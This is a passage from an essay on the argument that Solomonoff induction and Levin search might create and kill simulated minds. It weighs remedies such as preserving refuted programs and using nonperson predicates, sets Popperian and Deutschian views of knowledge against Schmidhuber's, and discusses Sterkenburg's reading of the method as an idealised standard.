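Several readers thought it would be enough to save every simulated person. One, Silas, suggested letting the AI create any model, as long as it reserved enough resources to run any person in it again later without a noticeable break. Another suggested moving each person into a simulation that would never end. The machine's capacity would then limit how many people it could create, though this second reader did not think this was a good solution.

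Saving a program takes little storage, because it is deterministic and a short record is enough to rebuild it. But a saved mind that never runs again is hardly better off than a deleted one, so the search would also have to keep running the programs it has refuted.

Keeping every program running slows the search less than it might seem. The earlier estimate of 2^l × t steps for Levin search already assumes that no programs are dropped, so dropping some can only make the search faster than that. Suppose that the programs not yet ruled out, including silent ones, have a thousandth of the total weight. A search that dropped the rest could divide all its time among these programs and run them 1,000 times as fast. A search that kept every program running would lose this speedup, and the longest program it could reach would be about 10 bits shorter.

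A nonperson predicate could recover some of that time. The search could use it to decide which refuted programs to drop, rather than which programs to run. It would drop a refuted program only if the predicate cleared everything the program had done and would go on to do. A false alarm would then waste some computing time but would not remove a hypothesis from the sum, so the loss guarantee would still hold in full.

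This undermines the "has to" in Kaye's premise, since a search can go on to better programs without stopping the ones that might be minds. But the remedy has serious limits. The search needs enough memory for every unfinished program, and the computer will fail one day. Silas suggested speeding up each simulated person so they could live out a normal life, but for Slow, an 80-year life would take about 2.5 million times as many steps as it had executed when it printed its wrong bit. Preserving people also does nothing about their suffering, as the reader who proposed logging an AI's inputs admitted, and someone in agony would be worse off in a search that never stopped.

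### Kaye's dilemma

Kaye thought his argument also had implications for how people learn. At the end of *SI murders people. a lot*, he wrote that either human minds work as Solomonoff induction does, and AGI researchers will one day murder AGIs in great numbers, or there must be another way to create knowledge, which the researchers are already using. He clearly preferred the second option, and wrote that he did not think AGI research requires murder.

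Many members of the Fallible Ideas list admired the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Popper held that people learn by guessing at explanations and trying to refute them, not by induction, which means drawing general conclusions from repeated observations. Deutsch developed this view in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that nobody will program an AGI until philosophers understand the creativity that produces new explanations. Someone with these views would already think Solomonoff induction was the wrong theory of knowledge, and the deaths would be one more reason to reject it.

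Popper often said that people can let their theories die in their stead. An animal that is wrong about a predator may be eaten, but a person can test a mistaken idea and abandon it. Kaye charges that in Solomonoff induction, the theory that dies may itself be a mind. Popper's method of guessing and refuting does not prevent this. If a researcher's guesses were running programs, and some of those programs were minds, refuting them would raise the same problem. The danger comes from what the hypotheses are made of and how people test them, whichever philosophy of science is correct.

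The two options therefore leave out many possibilities. A person could weigh hypotheses by simplicity and evidence, much as Solomonoff induction does, while considering only equations or short mindless programs. Kaye also claims, without explaining why, that the other way of learning must be a shorter program than an AGI based on Solomonoff induction. A human brain would probably fail this requirement because a dovetailer is very short, yet brains are his best example of something that learns without killing anyone.

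His example of the 52-digit number gives the second option some support. He imagined that the method would do poorly on a pattern that holds for so long before it fails, and remarked that people handled it fairly well. Mathematicians found the number by algebra, without checking all the smaller ones. The ideal method would cope too. Suppose that a program that checks for common factors is 50 bits longer than one that always prints "no common factor". The two agree until the 52-digit number, where the mixture loses about 50 bits on one very bad forecast, and from then on it relies on the program that checks. But no computer could get that far by checking one number after another. The mathematicians had understood something about the problem, and the loss theorem does not explain how they did so.

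Schmidhuber takes the opposite side. He calls Popper's idea of falsifiability vague and argues that scientists accept theories because they are simple. For example, everyone believes that apples fall on planets in other galaxies, although nobody can check, because a separate law for those apples would make physics more complicated. This is a reasonable argument that simplicity matters in science, but it doesn't show that scientists search through all programs, so Kaye's first option does not follow even if Schmidhuber is right.

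### A standard that nobody has to run

Kaye agreed with Temple's complaint that few people on LessWrong intend to run the method, and thought people there were more interested in approximations such as AIXI. But AIXI uses the full Solomonoff mixture, so nobody can run it either.

Supporters can turn Temple's complaint into a defence. In 1997 Solomonoff described his theory as a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this to philosophers' attempts to describe an ideally rational thinker. No actual person could be one, but people can still try to reason more like one. On this view, Solomonoff induction is a measure of how good prediction can be, and practical systems should come as close to it as their resources allow. Using the standard kills nobody, since comparisons like the one between the 1,000-bit program and its mindless substitute rely on the loss theorem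 and don't require anyone to run either program.

Sterkenburg doubts that the standard gives much guidance. The method has infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine, and the theory does not say which to approximate. They count as a standard because they eventually learn every computable pattern, but by Putnam's argument no approximation on a computer can do that. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Two approximations may never agree, so supporters who say the method's uncomputability doesn't matter because computers can approximate it cannot also say that the choice of universal machine doesn't matter because all the versions agree in the end.

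According to Sterkenburg, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. This matters for Kaye's worry because a designer who followed the advice without limit would eventually include programs that think. Sterkenburg instead recommends that designers think carefully about which patterns their method favours and whether these suit the data, since every method that a computer can run has to favour some patterns over others. A designer who wants to avoid creating minds can treat excluding them as one of these choices and use the loss theorem to estimate the resulting loss.
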